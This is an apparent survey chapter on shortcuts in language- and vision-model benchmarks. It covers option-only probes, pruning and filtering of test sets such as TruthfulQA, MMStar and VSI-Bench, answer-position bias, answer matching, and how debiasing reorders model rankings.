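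The pruning also changed what TruthfulQA tests, because it cut some categories much more than others. Only 6 of the 22 pairs on superstitions and 1 of the 10 on politics remain, compared with all 11 in a category about the speaker's location. Namjoo and colleagues still describe the losses as broad, since all 37 categories keep at least one pair. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing will happen, so deleting such questions weakens the negation shortcut. But it also removes questions that suit a test of common falsehoods very well.

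### The same features in other tests

Namjoo and colleagues ran the six-feature probe on 13 other datasets as well. The table gives a selection:

| Dataset | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Telling real answers from invented ones | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The same for medical answers | 0.821 |
| MultiNLI | Inference, hypothesis only | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference, hypothesis only | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Checking claims, claim only | 0.578 |
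| VitaminC | Checking claims, claim only | 0.550 |
| PIQA | Choosing a practical solution | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, a language model wrote the false answers, which average 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for the true ones. Without the features for length and word variety, the probe's AUC falls to 0.544. HaluBench, another test, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the probe's AUC on those is 0.971. Anyone who builds a test from existing questions should therefore audit them again.

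A low AUC on this list is less informative than a high one. SNLI scores only 0.591, although classifiers can label about two-thirds of it correctly from the words of the hypothesis. The six features do not include most of SNLI's giveaway words, such as "sleeping". TruthfulQA may have similar clues left. Namjoo and colleagues cite a fine-tuned language model that got 83% of the TruthfulQA binary questions right from the answers alone, though some of that success must come from knowing which statements are true.

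### Using language models as the filter

A model can easily guess the answers to some questions, including many in MMMU, from what it learned in pretraining, and training a probe on the test adds little. Builders can instead delete the questions that existing language models answer correctly without the image.

The test MMStar was built this way. Its builders explain in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) that many questions in existing tests did not need the image, and that some had leaked into training data. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), a text-only model could solve over half of ScienceQA, one of the six datasets from which MMStar takes its 1,500 questions. The builders excluded questions that language models had answered without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand.

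The filter seems to have worked. Brown and colleagues' text-only model scored 24.2 on MMStar before any training, close to random guessing, and gained only 5.4 points from training on the other questions. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, it started at nearly the same level (25.5) but gained 13.6 points. A filter that relied only on untrained models would have passed both tests, although a model could learn far more from VSI-Bench's text alone.

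*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) filtered MMMU in a similar way, then added more answer options and a setting in which the question appears inside the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU. This drop doesn't show how much guessing the filter removed, because the extra options also make lucky guesses rarer and models must first read the questions inside images.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied option-only pruning to text tests. They gave 17 open language models the answer options without the question, in four random orders. If a model picked the right option at least twice, they marked the question for removal. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the models' ordinary scores fell by about 23 points on average after pruning.

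Part of this drop comes from the method. A model that picks at random among four options will be right at least twice in four attempts on 26% of questions, even if the questions are sound. With 17 models in the pool, luck alone could flag most of a test. Cao and colleagues also tested the same models that did the filtering, and they did not compare the results with removing questions at random.

### Memory or knowledge

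Cao and colleagues attribute most of the models' success at answering from the options alone to contamination: the models had seen the test questions in training. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so a preference for certain positions can't explain it. Replacing the wrong options with ones from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, from 48.8% to 35.3%. They infer that the model remembered the original combination. But the original options also show what the question was probably about, and Balepur and colleagues found that models sometimes reconstruct the question from them.

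In a more direct experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its option-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Across three tests, the correlation between the number of leaked questions and the option-only score was above 0.9. Contamination can therefore produce high option-only scores, but because the researchers caused it themselves, these results don't show how much of a released model's score it explains.

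A Ukrainian law exam gives some evidence for the other explanation. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on 11,990 questions for aspiring appeal judges and found no sign that the models that scored high when shown only the options were recalling the published questions. One question asks what legal acts a child under 14 may perform alone. The right option, "minor everyday transactions", uses the wording of the civil code, while a wrong one says "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the code can choose between them without reading the question, so deleting it to remove the shortcut also removes a test of legal knowledge.

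### A different filter makes a different test

Ovcharov's filter was less likely than Cao and colleagues' rule to reject a question because of lucky guesses. Ovcharov gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and rejected the question if the model was right at least five times. Random guessing would lead to rejection only 2.7% of the time. The filter kept 8,128 questions, on which Haiku's option-only score was 20.4%, down from 38.3% on the full set and below the 25% expected by chance. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the kept questions correctly from the options alone. Filtering with one model therefore does little to stop a stronger one from finding the answers without the questions.

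Two probes can select different questions to delete from the same test. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues' language model selected 200 questions and their random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about 39. The two probes used somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the difference.

A pruned test can also be unfair to models similar to the one used to filter it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite with 18 different language models on the evaluation sets of four datasets. They trained the tested models separately from the filtering models, but a model's score still fell much more if it had the same pretrained base as the filter. Models with the same base probably find many of the same questions easy, so filtering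 with one removes many questions that the others would have answered correctly.

Strong filters can leave very little to measure. Most models scored 80–90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after Phang and colleagues filtered it with a large version of the model DeBERTa. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Human annotators had also often disagreed on the questions that remained.

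Doubtful labels may explain why human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after AFLite pruned it. AFLite deleted an example that pairs a man smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles", which plainly follows. It kept one that pairs an older gentleman speaking at a podium with "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, but many readers would call it entailment. Doubtful labels are hard for a probe to predict, so they can make up a larger share of the test after pruning, and builders need to recheck the labels of the questions they keep.

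Anyone who removes questions this way should also recount the answers that remain. After AFLite, SNLI had many more neutral examples than contradictions, so a guesser could gain by answering "neutral". In the law exam, the new skew is small. Ruling out Haiku's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only 26.5%.

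## Balancing answer positions and option wording in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test can give away answers through the position or wording of the correct option. Position is easier to fix, because the builder can reorder the options until each letter is correct equally often, without adding or deleting questions. Reordering does not remove differences in style or content between right and wrong options.

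### Skewed keys and favourite letters

An answer key is skewed if some letters are correct more often than others. In the Ukrainian law exam that Ovcharov studied, A is correct for 28.9% of the 11,990 questions and D for 21.5%, so always answering "A" scores 28.9%. New tests may well be skewed too if a language model wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put the correct answer at B, and that nearly all the models tested put it at D too rarely.

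A model's own preference for a letter is a fault of the model, and it can exist even if the key is perfectly even. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, saw the law exam's options without the questions and answered "A" 92% of the time. It scored 29.2% on the 8,128 questions that remained after Ovcharov's filtering, which looks like a sign that it recognised some right answers. To check, Ovcharov calculated what its habit alone would earn:

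H = Σ q(j) × s(j)

Here q(j) is how often the model picks position j, and s(j) is the share of questions for which position j is correct. For this model H is 28.7%, so the content of the options contributed at most about half a point. If every s(j) is 25%, H is 25% no matter how often a model picks each position.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed how strong such preferences were in the models of the time. They moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter and measured accuracy again. The last column averages their four results:

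| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Scores varied by up to 31 points depending on which letter was correct, but the averages across letters were within a point of the original scores. A preference for one letter can badly distort a score if the answer key is skewed, but it has little effect on the total if correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

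Zheng and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the letters. When they removed the letters and asked gpt-3.5-turbo for the text of its choice, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, hardly reduced the deviation. Position seems to matter more for some newer models. Given the law exam's options without the questions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option only 9–10% of the time, whether Ovcharov labelled the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits.

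Strong models now show little position preference on questions they can answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law school admission test changed the result on 0.5–6.2% of questions for frontier models. For small models, it changed the result on 25–30%, with gains and losses about equal. But a preference is hard to detect in a model that rarely has to guess. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba that could detect position preferences only where models scored roughly 60–95%.

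### Asking each question in every rotation

A builder can also ask each question several times and move every option one place along each time:

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Always answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | right |
| 2 | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | wrong |
| 3 | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | wrong |
| 4 | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | wrong |

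Suppose a test asks "What is the capital of Australia?" four times, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that always picks "A" is right exactly once. The same holds for every other question, so the model's average is exactly 25% even if the original answer key was skewed. If the builder gives credit only when all four answers are right, the model scores zero.

| Behaviour | Average over rotations | All four right |
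|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice each time | 25% | 0.4% |
| Knows 60% of the answers, otherwise "A" | 70% | 60% |
| Knows 60% of the answers, otherwise random | 70% | 60.2% |
| Right nine times in ten on every question | 90% | 65.6% |

All-or-nothing scoring removes nearly all the credit for guessing, but it also penalizes occasional mistakes. The model in the last row never guesses by position and still loses 24 points. Reporting both scores helps, although a large gap between them can come from either guessing or occasional mistakes.

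Rotating the options takes four times as many runs, and the four answers to one question don't count as answers to four independent questions. A builder who only wants each letter to be correct equally often can use one order per question and make each letter correct for a quarter of the questions. Randomly shuffling the options in 1,000 questions comes close, with each letter correct for about 250, give or take 14. The extra runs are worthwhile if the builder wants to know which answers depend on position. But four rotations cover only 4 of the 24 possible orders, so *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that the share of answers that change between rotations is a lower bound on the share that would change over all orders.

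Some options are hard to move to a different position. "None of the above" makes sense only at the end, and numerical options should be in order, according to guidelines for exam writers.

Zheng and colleagues instead used rotations to correct the model. They either averaged its probabilities for each option over the rotations, or estimated its letter preference from a small sample of questions and removed that preference from its predictions on the rest. The resulting score is for the corrected model, so it may overstate how well the model performs without the correction.

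### Clues in the worked examples

Evaluators often put a few solved questions before each test question to show the model the format. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA to measure how much models pick up from the answer positions in these examples. It has 1,000 questions made of random English words, each with four options that are also random words, one of which is randomly marked correct. The words give no clue to the answer, so a model without other clues should score about 25%.

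Nowak and colleagues gave 13 open models five solved examples and put the correct option in the same position in the examples and the test questions, trying each position in turn. The models averaged between 40% and 95%. The main clue was the repeated answer, since "B" is a good guess for the next question when all five examples end in "B". GPT-OSS-20B referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't, but still scored far above chance.

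Their remedy changes how the model sees the options and how it answers:

1. Put the same dash in front of every option instead of a letter.
2. Ask the model to finish with the full text of its chosen option.
3. Use a small language model to find the option most similar to that text, and count it as the answer.

| Average score on NonsenseQA | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4 | 54.0 |
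| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4 | 26.8 |

The five examples all have the same answer when answers are given as letters, but five different answers when they are given as full text, so the model has to notice that each was, say, second in its list. Asking for full text made more difference than replacing the letters. But the correct option is still in the same position every time, which may be why some models stayed well above 25%. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove position bias.

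On real tests, the method cut the variance of scores between placements to about a third on average, but hardly reduced it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The method can also lower scores where there is no planted clue. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 45.6% to 36.7% even though the researchers left the examples as they were, perhaps because the new format is harder for it.

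The experiment is a worst case, because few evaluators would put every correct answer in the same place. Shuffling the options separately in the examples and the test questions, or leaving out the examples, makes the repeated letter useless.

### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

Balancing answer positions does not stop a model from recognising the right option by its wording. Ovcharov showed models the options for 400 law questions without the questions, and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last, so it strongly preferred the end of the list. But its average over the four positions was 35.7%, and a model that ignored the wording would average 25%. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged 50.2%.

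*TruthfulQA* (2021) is the best-documented attempt to repair the wording of a test. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans meant models to answer in their own words, and collected several true and false reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases, to help with grading. They also made a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones.

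*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, 2025) showed that paraphrased answer options in TruthfulQA gave the answer away. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. The false options are that you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself, so the true one, that nothing happens, stands out even to someone who hasn't seen the question. A guesser can also rule out options that mean the same thing. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both listed, neither can be the only right answer.

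At least one of the two tricks worked on all but 37 of 256 sampled questions. Always picking the odd one out scored 73%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Turner estimated that combining the tricks would score 79.6%, though a labelling error may have made this slightly too high. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks without access to the questions scored 66.6%.

The builders responded with Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which gives each question one true and one false option. They chose the false option by hand to express the misconception, and kept its length and format similar to the true one's where they could. The original scoring compared the probability of each answer, and the weakness arose when other researchers began showing models all the options together. Evans and colleagues conclude that models had not exploited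 the weakness much and that past results are probably valid. They found that nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version than on the old, and argue that capable models should have done better on the old one if the extra options had revealed the answer.

That comparison rules out heavy use of the trick but not moderate use, because having only two options also makes lucky guesses easier. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing would score 80% on the new version and 69% on the old if it guessed randomly on the rest. If it used the odd-one-out rule instead and 73% of its guesses were right, it would score 89% on the old version, and the trick would show up in the comparison. If only 40% of those guesses were right, it would score 76% on the old version, still below its score on the new one.

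### Scores from the options alone

The new version has its own clues to the right answer. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a test had no training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and tested it on the other half.

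| Test | Random guessing | Model trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, new version | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Models that see only the options and have had no training score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After training, however, the small model scored higher on GoldenSwag.

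Some of the 83% must come from knowing which claims are true. But the six-feature probe described earlier got 68.9% of the answers right using style alone.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful shortcuts from legitimate reasoning. Three large models saw only the answer options, chose one, and then guessed the question. The researchers counted a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the shortcut rate from 83% to 6%. They criticise Chandak and colleagues for treating every correct answer chosen without the question as a flaw.

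The two 83% figures come from different experiments, and the small trained model never had to guess a question. The 6% is also probably too low. TruthfulQA's options often repeat the question, and some options in the lake example mention staring at your reflection. A model can easily recover the question from these and still choose the true option because it begins with "Nothing".

### Repairs that add new faults

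Builders have tried to fix weak options by having language models write additional ones. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten this way, and also dropped easier questions. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that some of the new difficulty is spurious. The share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that is correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an atomic number changes, and a model is marked wrong if it picks the machine-written option "does not change" instead of "zero".

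GoldenSwag had mixed results too. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to correct the writing faults in TruthfulQA questions, it introduced a new fault in 56% of them. These rates are rough because they come from language models acting as judges, which agreed with a human annotator on about 80% of writing faults.

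Ovcharov replaced the wrong options of 197 law questions with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers the result as exploitable as the original, because a guesser can avoid whatever the model picks, but this seems too pessimistic, since ruling out the model's choice and guessing among the other three would score only 27.7%. The model's score with the question shown fell by less than five points, so the repair was fairly successful against this model. Nobody knows whether a probe trained on the new options could exploit them.

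Another solution is to move the content from the options into the question. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, lists numbered statements in the question and offers options such as "i and iii". Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option questions without the question text, and 64.2% and 80.8% with it. This format suits questions that ask which statements are true but would be clumsy for many others.

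### Grading free answers

Leaving out the options removes their clues. In a method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model answers the bare question and a second model decides whether its reply means the same as a reference answer. They compared several scoring methods with reliable grades, using Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 if two graders always agree. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems that a program can grade, multiple-choice results reached 0.26, while answer matching reached 0.97 even with a grader of 1.7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions that people had graded by hand, recent models used as graders agreed with the human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

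Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, even with the extra grading, because models write longer replies when they have options to compare.

The loss of coverage is more serious. "Which of the following is the smallest?" has no answer without its options, and many other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half and left a larger share from science and mathematics. A test builder can keep some of the removed questions by listing several acceptable answers. TruthfulQA already has such lists, and the paraphrases that ruined its multiple-choice version are useful in those lists. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the grader by giving vague replies or several answers at once.

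Removing the answer options raises the standard and reduces lucky guesses, both of which lower scores, so the drop doesn't measure shortcuts. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on four medical tests and found that removing the options widened the gap between small models and their larger counterparts from 10.1 points to 13.4. The paper concludes that multiple choice makes small models look better than they are, which is true, but lucky guesses are enough to explain the effect. If models guess at random among four options whenever they don't know the answer, multiple choice shrinks every gap by a quarter, so a gap of 10.1 points would be 13.5 without guessing.

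Asking for free-form answers also leaves the answer prior in place. In VQA's free-form task, "2" was still a good guess when a question began "How many". A test builder who drops the options still has to balance the answers within each group of questions.

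## How debiased test sets change the ranking of models

Many people use test scores only to find out which model is better, so debiasing matters to them only if it changes the comparison. Debiasing can lower every score by the same amount, but it can also widen or narrow the gaps between models, or change their order. Lower scores are not evidence that the gaps have changed, and the gaps can widen without changing the order.

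### When the order flips

Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers, and the usual one is right for 80% of the questions in every group. Model A works out 60% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Model B works out only 50% and gives the usual answer for the rest. Model C works out 60%, like A, and gives the usual answer for the rest, like B.

| Model | Works out | If unsure | Original test | Balanced test |
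|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | tosses a coin | 80% | 80% |
| B | 50% | gives the usual answer | 90% | 75% |
| C | 60% | gives the usual answer | 92% | 80% |

B leads A by ten points on the original test but trails it by five on the balanced one. B and C both score lower on the balanced test, but C's lead over B grows from two points to five. C and A tie on the balanced test, because C's 12-point lead on the original came entirely from better guessing.

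For other numbers, let k_A and k_B be the shares that A and B work out, and p the share of the usual answer. A gets (1 − k_A)/2 of the original questions wrong, and B gets (1 − k_B)(1 − p) wrong. On the balanced version every model scores (1 + k)/2, so the model that works out more always leads. The order of A and B therefore flips if

k_B < k_A and (1 − k_B)(1 − p) < (1 − k_A)/2

With the example's values of k, the ranking flips only if p is above 60%. If A worked out 90% of the answers and p were still 80%, B would have to work out more than 75% to lead on the original test. The ranking cannot flip if both models guess in the same way, because the model with the higher k then scores higher on both versions.

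The calculation assumes that the builder balances the test by keeping a random selection of questions with each answer, and that a model works out common and rare answers equally often. The second assumption is doubtful. B gets every common-answer question right and half of the rare-answer ones, but so would a model that never guesses and recognises every red apple but only half of the green ones. That model would have the same scores as B on both versions, and it would have worked out 90% of the original answers. B's errors don't show whether it guesses, because with two possible answers every mistake on a rare-answer question is the usual answer.

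The builder can see this flip without deleting any questions by calculating balanced accuracy. Reliably detecting a five-point gap takes about 500 balanced questions, by the standard-error rules given earlier. If the builder balances by discarding questions, the original test would need about 1,250 to leave that many.

### Changed orders in visual question answering

VQA-CP, which makes the most common training answers mostly wrong at test time, produced some large changes in the ranking of models. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, who built it, also designed a model called GVQA to rely less on answer frequencies. They based GVQA on SAN, one of the older models they tested. GVQA recognises what is in the picture separately from deciding what kind of answer would fit, and its recognition part never receives the question's opening words, such as "What color is the".

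| Model | Original VQA | VQA-CP from original VQA | VQA v2 | VQA-CP from VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA | 51.1 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 31.3 |
| SAN | 55.9 | 26.9 | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| NMN (neural module network) | 54.8 | 29.6 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| MCB | 61.0 | 34.4 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

GVQA is last on both ordinary tests, but first on one version of VQA-CP and second on the other. SAN and NMN also swap places in both versions. The test sets have over 100,000 questions each, so the choice of questions can hardly explain such differences. But a model's score may also depend on how the questions were divided by chance between training and test sets, so Agrawal, Batra and colleagues repeated the VQA v2 division with four random seeds. GVQA beat SAN every time, by an average of 7.1 points with a standard error of 1.4.

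That makes the flip real, but it doesn't show that GVQA is better in general. Its lead on the VQA v2 version of VQA-CP comes mostly from yes/no questions, where it scored 58.0 and SAN scored 38.4. On questions with answers other than yes/no or a number, the scores were 22.1 and 21.7. Teney and colleagues showed that a method can gain a lot on VQA-CP's yes/no questions just by not following the training frequencies. GVQA probably does more than that, since it also beat SAN by 3.1 points on the yes/no questions of ordinary VQA v2. But its overall score there was lower, so it must have done worse on the other questions.

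Tail accuracy on GQA-OOD, which counts only questions with rare answers, changes the order much less:

| Model | GQA | GQA-OOD tail |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 59.6 | 49.8 |
| MMN | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| MCAN | 56.3 | 46.5 |
| BAN4 | 54.7 | 47.2 |
| BUTD | 51.6 | 42.1 |

Only MCAN and BAN4 change places, and the swap could easily be due to chance. BAN4 leads on the tail by 0.7 points, or about seven questions, and each model's tail score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over repeated training runs.

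The disagreement is much larger for methods that try to remove a model's bias. Kervadec and colleagues compare an ordinary model (BUTD) with three such methods applied to it:

| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | GQA | GQA-OOD tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 42.1 |
| RUBi | 61.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 | 35.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 56.4 | 52.0 | 39.7 | 32.2 |
| BP | 63.2 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 30.8 |

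VQA-CP reverses the VQA v2 order for five of the six pairs of models and puts Learned-Mixin first, while the GQA-OOD tail keeps the GQA order exactly and puts the ordinary model first. The underlying questions are different, which may explain part of the disagreement. But both tests are supposed to penalise reliance on the usual answer, and a developer choosing among these methods would reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they used.

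### Wider gaps on VSI-Bench-Debiased

When Brown and colleagues removed the most guessable questions from VSI-Bench, the video test, they ran seven models with and without the videos:

| Model | With video, original | With video, debiased | Blind, original | Blind, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 58.3 | 46.9 | 32.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
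| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 38.4 | 32.5 | 25.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0 | 31.9 | 25.9 | 20.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 21.2 |

Every score fell. The difference between scores with and without video grew most for the two models that had scored highest without video on the original test, by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S and 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

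Most of the widening follows from the guessing formula. Cambrian-S answers 47% of the original test's questions blind, so the video can help only with the remaining 53%. The model gained 36% of that remainder with video, and 38% of the corresponding remainder on the debiased test. If the share had stayed at 36%, the difference would still have grown by 5.3 of the 6.8 points. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the same calculation explains 2.8 of the 4.3 points. These figures are rough because numerical questions in VSI-Bench give partial credit. But they suggest that dividing the gain from video by the remaining room on the original test would have shown most of what the debiased test shows about these two models.

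The only change in the ranking with video was that InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third, passing the two InternVL2.5 models. On the debiased test it leads InternVL2.5-26B by 3.1 points both with and without video, so the video helps the two models equally, and the rise doesn't show that InternVL3-9B relied less on shortcuts. It may have learned more about the usual sizes of things, or it may have benefited from the changed mix of question types.

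### How much order random removal destroys

A *rank correlation* expresses how closely two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's tau compares models two at a time. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

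Readers need to know which models are covered to interpret either number. For the five GQA models in the table above, Spearman's rho between the GQA scores and the tail scores is 0.87. Adding two baselines that never see the picture raises it to 0.95, because both tests rank them at the bottom. A test builder can therefore get a high correlation by including some very weak models.

Namjoo and colleagues pruned 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs to weaken clues such as negation, leaving a set called TruthfulQA-476. They scored 14 open models, from the small distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on both the pruned and full sets, and Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.915. This suggests a slight change in order, though any smaller test changes the order somewhat by chance. For 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, rho averaged 0.961 with a standard deviation of 0.034, and 8% of the subsets had a lower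 rho than the pruned set.

Kendall's tau is a better measure of the size of the difference. It was 0.827 for the pruned set and averaged 0.910 for the random ones. With 14 models there are 91 pairs, so pruning reversed about eight and random removal about four. Much of the disagreement with the full test may therefore be sampling noise, and the other four reversals are weak evidence that pruning did something more. The 8% is imprecise because it is only four subsets out of 50, and the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

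The researchers repeated the comparison at other sizes, with ten random subsets for each:

| Pairs kept | Audit-Prune | AFLite | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| 476 | 0.915 | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| 536 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.964 |
| 588 | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.971 |

The paper's own method, Audit-Prune, gives a lower correlation than random removal at three sizes and a higher one at the fourth. If pruning exposed a consistent difference in how much the models relied on negation, the correlation should fall as the builder removes more of the clue. It doesn't fall steadily, though 14 models may be too few to show a small effect.

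### Filters that penalise their own relatives

Filtering a test set with a model can change the ranking for a reason unrelated to answer frequencies. In the AFLite experiments described earlier, Phang and colleagues also ranked their 18 models on every filtered set. Models that shared the filter's pretrained base usually fell several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked too low to fall further. The ranking also varied from filter to filter when models that shared the filter's base were excluded.

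Some of that variation is probably noise. After the strongest filters, all the models scored within about ten points of each other on the two inference datasets, so a few more correct answers could move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues allow that filtered sets may be unsuitable for comparing models, or that the order may become more random simply because the remaining questions are too hard. They suggest filtering with several different models at once, which would spread the penalty across those models. This would not help with the doubtful labels that all the filters tend to keep.

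Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calls such patterns, which are predictable but don't come from ability, ranking artifacts. The extreme case is a test made only of questions that one model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models score badly. A person tested only on questions they had got wrong would also score zero, so the score doesn't measure how well anyone performs the task. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object more generally that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores while obscuring the abilities that people want to measure. The argument is strongest against tests made entirely of failures and applies less to filters that remove only some of the questions a model gets right.

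A newer case suggests that the penalty can be confined to a few models. MMLU-Pro's builders used a panel of models to remove easy MMLU questions. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) examined the MMLU questions that survived. On these questions, the order of models changed more than on random sets or on sets matched for difficulty. The changes were mainly near the score expected from guessing and among models of the Llama-2 family, which accounted for half of the panel's votes. Li could not establish that any panel model had swapped order with a model unrelated to the panel.

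### SMART filtering and human preferences

Some builders filter a test without wanting to change the order. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, use a panel of seven open models to find questions that add little to a comparison. They remove 90% of the questions that all seven answer correctly with high confidence, along with those that all seven answer confidently from the options alone. They also thin out clusters of similar questions. This cut three tests by 48% on average:

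| Test | Removed | Kendall's tau with the full test | Arena correlation, full | Arena correlation, filtered | Arena correlation, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.9% | 0.951 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 43.0% | 0.978 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 0.965 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

The last three columns compare the scores of 29 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Agreement rose clearly on ARC and barely on MMLU, and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. The random-removal column shows that the gain on ARC did not come from shrinking the test set.

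The gain on ARC probably comes more from wider gaps between the models' scores than from changes in their order. Gupta and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It can rise when the scores spread out, even if no model changes place. On the full ARC, the best model scored 93.9% and the eighth-best 90.2%. After filtering, they scored 83.0% and 72.4%, so the gap grew from 3.7 points to 10.6. Judging by Kendall's tau, only about ten of the 406 pairs of models changed order.

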